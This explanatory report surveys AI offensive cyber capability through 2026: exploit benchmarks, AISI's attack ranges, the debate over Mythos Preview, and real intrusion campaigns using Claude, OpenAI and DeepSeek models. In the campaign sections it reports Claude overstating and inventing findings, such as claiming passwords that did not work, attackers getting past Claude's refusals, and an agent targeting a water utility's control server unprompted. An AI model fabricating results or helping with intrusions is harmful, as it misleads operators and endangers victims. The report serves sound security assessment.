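On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Those scores aren't comparable with the ones from May, because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and removed the time limit. OpenAI's table also lists Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at 30.4%.

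### Tests on current software

OpenAI also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and asked it to find and exploit new flaws without expert help. Astra took 29 hours to build a complete attack on the browser. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary account to full control. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical.

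GPT-6 Astra had less success against the best-defended systems in tests by Irregular, an outside company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in systems including a common database system and a modern mobile device. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also built a browser exploit, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the exploit wouldn't have been enough against a normal installation.

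Both sets of results may be right, since the targets were different and OpenAI gave Astra more than a day on the browser. OpenAI has not named its targets because their users may still be exposed, so outsiders cannot yet check its claim that Astra can break into fully hardened software. The evidence that Astra can break into many less protected systems is much stronger, because Irregular found it independently.

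### How far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was

New models generally outperform earlier ones, so an improvement alone doesn't justify alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with the rate at which models were already improving. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend predicted, and GPT-5.5 about three months earlier.

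Both figures are uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few of the harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so any fault in those tests affects the index. ExploitGym, for example, contains many flaws that nobody can exploit. Its makers told Epoch that perhaps 60–70% of the tasks are possible with defences off, which would make Mythos Preview's 157 successes roughly a quarter of the possible total. Epoch corrected for this and found that the exact correction made little difference.

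The index mostly measures how well models build exploits. The best models had nearly mastered every public test of finding flaws available to Epoch, so it counted the vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations with access to Mythos Preview had recorded. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected the counts to rise further, because organisations often record a flaw publicly some time after finding it.

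### The case that Mythos was overhyped

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch replied that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and that others used tests on which both models scored too close to the maximum for a better model to stand out. This answers the claim that the two models were equal, but doesn't explain why no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5, which was itself ahead of the trend. OpenAI's filters may be part of the reason, since they stopped the model in ExploitGym.

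A more specific objection came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a free data-transfer program built into many products. Mythos Preview's report on curl listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the project's security team checked all five and confirmed only one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and one was "just a bug". Epoch counts all four as false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

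Curl was an unusually hard test. Its developers had reviewed and tested it for decades and had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, so the easier flaws were probably gone. Stenberg's result is good evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't find serious flaws in all the software it scans. It also suggests that earlier AI tools were already good at finding such flaws. But software with fewer careful maintainers, including much of what a town hall uses, may have many more flaws left. The result also doesn't show how well Mythos Preview builds exploits, because the scan found hardly anything to exploit.

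The first scan also missed some flaws. In *curl up 2026 summary*, curl's maintainer, Stenberg (2026), was careful to call the May result the outcome of Mythos's "first scan". He wrote that an Anthropic scanner examined the code again in November, at curl's request, and reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities, rating one as medium and 44 as low. That is far more than the one in the May result, but none was rated severe, and Stenberg thought that other people with good AI tools would probably have found the flaws anyway. The second scan therefore weakens the claim that curl had almost no flaws left to find, but not the claim that Anthropic's models had no special advantage in finding them.

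AISLE, a security start-up, made a similar argument about much weaker models. According to Epoch, it claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. If so, some impressive flaws can be spotted without a frontier model. However, recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is easier than finding that piece in a large program, and much easier than building an exploit. AISLE's claim does not weaken the Firefox and ExploitBench results.

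If AISLE is right that small open models are good enough to find serious flaws, limiting access to Mythos does less to stop attackers from finding them, and the difficulty of building exploits matters more. But defenders can run the same models, with many searching in parallel.

Higher spending is the best alternative explanation for the surge at the 21 organisations. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, so many companies gained both a better model and far more computing power for finding bugs. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch therefore doesn't treat the 142% and 262% figures as proof of a leap in ability. Whichever explanation is right, the flaws are real and need patching.

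Giving different models the same task and the same number of attempts is one way to separate ability from spending. Anthropic's internal test on open-source projects comes close to this. Epoch reports that Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, in 61.5%. In OpenAI's results, Astra also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests the finding of flaws in browser engines, by 85.4% to 79.1%. That gap is much smaller than the one on the rebuilt exploit test, perhaps partly because a score of 79% leaves a model's successor little room to improve.

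Spending is a weaker explanation for the gap in exploit-building. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt on ExploitBench, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7. But every model had the same 300 turns, and Lee and Brumley found that the weaker ones often stopped making progress with many turns left, so paying for longer attempts would probably not have got them much further.

Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. It thought the model's main benefits to bug-hunters were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. These could still matter a great deal, because a maintainer with only a few hours a week can't check hundreds of doubtful reports.

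## Tests of taking over whole networks

A model that can exploit a flaw on one machine still has to find its way through the rest of the network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

### How AISI's tests work

AISI began measuring AI models' hacking ability in 2023 by questioning them in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges. In these, a model attacks a small, self-contained system and proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. AISI grades the challenges by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of them. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and eight require at least ten years in the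 field.

No model could solve any expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from the internet. AISI gives the model ordinary security-testing tools and the goal of stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses that AISI put there, steal passwords, and take apart an unfamiliar program to see how it works.

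The route has 32 steps, such as taking control of the next machine. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones that mark a model's progress towards the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps. It reports how many runs reached the end and how many steps a model completed on average.

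Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model uses tokens to read the output of its commands as well as to reason, so the limit restricts how many things it can try. The surrounding software condenses earlier work so that the model can still use it later in the run.

Models got further as AISI allowed them more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A model's score on a range therefore depends on the budget, and an attacker who spent more could probably do better. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, less than most experts would charge for a morning's work.

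### The first complete takeovers

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The six-step difference matters because an intruder who stops halfway hasn't reached the database.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes control systems for industrial equipment. But it got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

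AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

With only ten runs each, luck could explain the newer version's improvement from three successes to six on The Last Ones. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was a stronger model.

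By the summer, The Last Ones was becoming too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

### Why reports give different figures for the same model

AISI reported that one version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones 30% of the time and a stronger version 60%. Both figures are correct, but they are easy to confuse because Anthropic used the same name for both versions. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners received the stronger version, so the 60% figure is the better guide to what they could do.

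The token budget can also change a result. AISI has six capture-the-flag challenges that it expects to take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too.

Reports also differ in what they count. AISI sometimes uses all 96 of its capture-the-flag challenges and sometimes only the 70 that allow comparison with older models. Its charts of The Last Ones show some models' best attempts alongside averages, and a model whose best attempt reaches step 32 may usually stop much earlier. Testers may also leave the developer's safeguards on or switch them off, a choice that decided how well GPT-5.5 did on ExploitGym.

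### How fast the ability is growing

AISI estimates the speed of progress from its capture-the-flag challenges, since it had too few ranges to show a trend. It first works out how long each challenge would take a human expert, by timing people on more than a third of the challenges and relying on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses each model's success rates to estimate a time horizon, the length of challenge that the model would solve 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this was 16 minutes, which is how long an expert would need, not how long the model worked.

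AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

AISI made the eight-month estimate in November 2025 and the 4.7-month estimate in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

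Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used the same general method with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from time horizons on software tasks measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

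| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The agreement makes it unlikely that the trend comes from a quirk in AISI's challenges. The trend also doesn't depend on any one model, because AISI's 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

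The estimates are least reliable for the newest models. AISI's longest challenge takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, so these challenges can't show how much harder a task it could complete. AISI kept the cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what a model can do with a normal token budget.

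### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI ran the same tests on two open-weight models. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on the capture-the-flag challenges, which put it four months behind the best closed models. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models.

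GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that a stalled run is hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or may have been unable to keep a long plan going. If the problem is planning, better software around the model might fix it, even if the model knows no more about hacking than before.

The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its low score isn't necessarily reassuring, because a full run cost only $1.19 and an attacker who can pick the easiest of a thousand networks doesn't need a model that can finish a difficult one. The PaperCut attacker also succeeded with a DeepSeek model.

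AISI also warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, because it compared them with models from before that jump.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has deliberate weaknesses, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, called Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

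Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and security software on individual machines. AISI did not plant a way in. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to find out whether a model could discover an unplanned attack path.

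The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a username or password for any of the company's systems. AISI gave them one objective, to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section, and no advice on how to do it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
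| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines reported the five hours, and some news coverage compared them with the five months that AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one. A fair comparison would need the time a skilled human team takes to break into Zero Energy.

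AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The NCSC answered with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which calls on organisations to respond.

How the models got in may matter more than how quickly. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges. Defenders can block known techniques one by one, but that doesn't work against an attacker who can find new ones for the network in question.

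GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy but could nearly complete The Last Ones, which suggests that Zero Energy was much harder. AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, OpenAI released Sol to a few partners in June and GPT-6 Astra in September, so its models went from no successes to success in every completed run within about one release.

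### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards before launch. The $168 is what a successful run costs someone who already has unrestricted access. A criminal would first have to get past the safeguards, steal access from an approved user, or wait for an equally capable open-weight model.

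Security software ran automatically on the network's machines, but no human or AI team was there to investigate alarms and shut the intruder out. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's built-in protections for login details because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. AISI thinks the models in effect began as an intruder who already had a foothold. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. They still had no passwords and had to defeat the internal protections, so it gives better evidence of what they could do after getting in. The error can't have made the range easy, since Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

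The test may also have been harder than a real attack because the models had no internet access or human help. AISI did not measure how much the models could assist a skilled attacker. It described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because better software around the models or a larger budget might have improved them.

### Whether Irregular's findings conflict with AISI's

In September, the security company Irregular reported that it had seen no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every completed run.

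Irregular got its result from FrontierCyber, its set of challenges on real products, in which Elite is the highest level of difficulty.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The levels are Irregular's rough predictions of difficulty. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The zeros at the Elite level are still informative, because Astra solved many challenges at every other level.

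The two tests differ mainly in their targets. To break into a hardened product in FrontierCyber, a model typically has to find a flaw in a product whose maker may have spent years removing flaws. A network, by contrast, contains many products that somebody has connected and configured, and a mistake in how they fit together can let an intruder in even if each product is sound. After testing Mythos Preview, the security company XBOW found that many weaknesses emerge only from configuration or from the interaction of components that are secure individually. It also found that access to a running system was often more useful to the model than access to source code.

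Irregular also ran tests that more closely resemble AISI's, and Astra did well on them. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks with many stages, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It also succeeded on every attempt at a set of smaller network attack simulations.

The two findings are compatible, because AISI's result doesn't show that Astra can defeat the best-protected individual products, and Irregular's doesn't show that a carefully built network is safe from Astra. Part of the difference lies in what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy was well designed, but it wasn't fully up to date and nobody was monitoring it, so a stricter definition would exclude it.

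OpenAI gives its Critical rating to models that can either exploit zero-days in many hardened systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. AISI considers that its results support the rating, particularly because they show the ability to devise new attacks. Irregular's results give reason to doubt the ability to exploit zero-days in hardened systems, but OpenAI's own browser and operating-system tests are evidence for it.

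### From a simulated network to a real one

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can reliably take over Zero Energy. This is much weaker evidence about hardened networks in general, because AISI used the same network each time, and every run could have benefited from an unusual weakness in it. AISI plans to test a new version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, which will help to distinguish the model's ability to break in from its ability to move around inside.

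Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. A larger network would take longer to explore and might confuse the model. But it would also contain more mistakes to exploit and employees who can be tricked, so it isn't clear that a real network would be harder to take over.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. An agent in a range can try a noisy method, fail and try again, whereas on a monitored network the first failure might get it locked out. Irregular's results suggest that the newer models are not much better at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of Irregular's evasion challenges and Sol on 51%, even though Astra was well ahead on most of the other tests. A network with a good security team may therefore hold out much better than Zero Energy did.

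Defenders would have to act quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than 16 hours, so an attack that began on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning. Many organisations have nobody watching their networks at the weekend, so a test range without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

A town hall with one technician and an unpatched server is probably more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, and several later models have done as well or better on The Last Ones range.

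## Attacks in which people used AI agents

Criminals and spies were using AI agents to attack real organisations months before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from AI developers, who can read what attackers typed to their models, and from security companies, which sometimes find the servers attackers used.

### Data theft and extortion in summer 2025

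In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords, moved through victims' networks and copied out data that included medical records and social security numbers. It then read the stolen financial records to work out what each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal gave the agent written instructions and a list of preferred methods, and directed the work throughout, but Anthropic found that the model made some strategic decisions, such as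 which data to take. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report whether any victim paid.

### The Chinese espionage campaign

Anthropic detected a more automated operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of breaches, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

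Human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each operation into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The copies surveyed the target, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took by its intelligence value. At the busiest times they made several requests per second, far more than a person could. The operators stepped in to approve the move from surveying to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and the choice of data to steal. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

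Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of activity that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. This share of the effort doesn't show how much the result depended on AI, since ten minutes spent choosing a target may matter more than four hours of scanning. The figure also doesn't seem to include building the software that ran the campaign. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built that software and called it the hardest part. Klein also estimated that the same work would have needed a team of about ten without AI. That comes closer to measuring what AI added, but it is still one company's guess.

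Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By 2026, some criminals were using agents to do the checking too.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

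Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He added that the techniques were all standard and that security products could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the model's work was. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that Anthropic had not answered the outlet's requests for technical information.

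Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers Beaumont, because some defenders could act on the findings, though it doesn't answer Easterly. Indicators such as server addresses can help to confirm that an attack took place, but only the attackers' exchanges with Claude would show how much of it the model carried out.

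Dan Tentler, a specialist in security breaches, doubted that attackers could get so much useful work out of models that often refused or failed when other people used them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also questioned how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into, so four successes could be a good or a bad result. Low success rates matter less when each attempt is cheap, as later campaigns showed.

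Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. Saade suggested they may have wanted Anthropic to notice, as a message to Washington. Or they may have thought Claude was the best model for the job.

Other organisations have since described attacks run in much the same way. These reports make Anthropic's account more believable, but they don't confirm the 80–90% figure.

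### The theft of Mexican government data

Outsiders had better evidence for a campaign against Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, because the Israeli start-up Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. According to Claims Journal (2026), Gambit concluded that the attacker had broken into the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

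The attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' login details and material related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so 195 million can't be a count of individual victims. Live Science reported that the attacker also took 15.5 million vehicle registration records.

Claude first warned that the requests looked malicious, and it continued to refuse some of them. But the attacker bypassed its safeguards, and the model then ran thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker set the general aim of collecting as many government identities as possible and asked Claude where else to find them, so Gambit thought that some of the break-ins were opportunistic.

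The attacker also used OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. However, Dragos, an industrial security company, found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and written structured reports in Spanish. Both statements may be true, since a request to summarise a file may not look like part of an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

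The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that the attacker had breached its systems. Gambit also had a commercial reason to attract attention, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos's *AI in the Breach* makes the central claim more credible. It analyses more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI, although Dragos received the files through Gambit.

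Dragos focused on the Monterrey water utility. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that linked it to the systems controlling the water supply, identified the server as a valuable target without being told to, and tried a large number of passwords. None worked. Dragos found no new techniques and no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Claude mainly helped by working quickly and identifying a target that the attacker would probably have missed.

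### Anthropic's cases from 2026

In its September 2026 review, Anthropic tried to assess how much more harm attackers had done with AI than they would have done without it. It calls this difference "uplift" and considers whether AI let attackers finish a break-in sooner (speed), attack more victims at once (scale), or get further into each victim's systems and data (depth).

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for speed and scale. Some attackers went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours, and single operators handled dozens of victims. But nobody can rerun a campaign without AI, so Anthropic compares each one with its own judgement of what similar attackers could have done a year earlier. It presents uplift as a way of thinking about cases and doesn't quantify it.

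In one of the most serious cases, Anthropic linked an espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. Microsoft had already described the hotel part of the campaign in July.

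Anthropic also traced a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates and targeted about 50 organisations. The group stole student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. Its agents searched for new flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. A French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 political organisations and suppliers. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions, then built a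 site where anyone could search by name for people associated with the targeted movement.

Anthropic argues that commentators worry too much about AI writing exploits and too little about how it speeds up the other stages of an attack. The attackers in the review used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos or Fable.

If Anthropic is right, restricting Mythos-class models prevents only part of the harm, because less capable models can already carry out most of an ordinary intrusion. Building exploits could still become more important. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites, and the Chinese-speaking group's zero-day research suggests that others are trying to find many such flaws.

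### Findings from other companies and governments

Security companies and government agencies have described similar attacks, often without help from the model's developer. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers reported that a small group of hackers had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. GreyNoise documented the PaperCut campaign from the attacker's server.

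The clearest evidence on cost comes from a campaign that began on 25 September, in which one hacker set agents to work on more than 1,200 websites over several weeks. The agents broke into the websites of about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) attributes the finding to researchers at NorForge. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker used DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, and that the AI cost about $5,000. That is about $4 per website and $50 per break-in, not counting the hacker's time.

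In November, Google reported what it believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for patches to popular software, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and used it without waiting for approval. The attackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. People still had to build the system and connect it to AI models, so only the intrusions were fully automated. The agents left a lot of evidence, which should make them easier to detect.

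Google's finding came at about the time experts had expected. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reported in November 2025 that specialists had been warning for months that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show whether AI found them, and August may have been an unusual month. Many AI-written exploits don't work. After the makers of PHP, a language used to build websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most were useless and probably came from AI.

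Other reports show how widely attackers now use agents:

- **Stolen credentials:** In September, a criminal's agents obtained thousands of login credentials for outside services in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).
- **Stolen AI credit:** In October, an attacker using an autonomous model broke into accounts on the coding platform OpenCode and spent users' money. The attack affected 1.4% of users, and some lost as much as $1,700.
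- **Emergency services:** In November, the security company Acronis described one operator who had used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services (Acronis' *BOSSAI*).
- **Unauthorised payments:** India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, warned in November that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business processes to trigger payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026)).

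### How much AI added

The published success rates vary greatly, partly because the targets were so different.

| Campaign | Targets | Organisations broken into |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | 4 |
| French-speaking activist, spring 2026 | 42 | At least 14 |
| PaperCut, August 2026 | 1,005 on an early list | At least 395 |
| Company websites, September–October 2026 | More than 1,200 | About 100 |

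The Chinese group chose valuable organisations that were probably well defended, while the PaperCut attacker looked for anyone running one vulnerable program. The PaperCut attacker's much higher success rate therefore doesn't mean that its agents were better. For the same reason, the table can't show whether agents are more effective than people.

Attackers have long used ordinary scripts to exploit the same flaw on thousands of machines, so a high number of victims doesn't prove that AI made the difference. Scripts work for the first step of an attack because it is nearly identical everywhere. They are much less useful once the attacker is inside, where each network has different machines, passwords and mistakes. The best evidence that AI added something therefore comes from what agents did after getting in. In Monterrey, the model identified an unfamiliar server as important, and in the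 PaperCut campaign, agents took full control of 12 networks.

AI seems to have helped less skilled attackers mostly by letting one person do work that used to need several specialists. There is less evidence that it has let experts do things they couldn't do before. Similarly, Dragos had seen AI make industrial systems easier for intruders to find, but had not seen it give attackers new ways to disrupt them.

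### Whether the attack feared for 2026 has happened

When Axios reported Anthropic's private warning in March, it added that one person briefed on the coming models thought a large-scale attack could happen in 2026. Axios didn't define "large-scale".

If the term refers to the number of victims, such attacks have happened. They include the PaperCut and website campaigns, each run by one attacker. The Mexican thefts were also large in the amount of personal data taken, but they began before the warning.

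There is no well-documented public example of an attack that seriously disrupted a country, a city or an essential service and in which AI agents did most of the work. The known attackers mostly stole data, passwords and money. The closest case to an attack on an essential service was in Monterrey, where the agent failed to reach the control systems.

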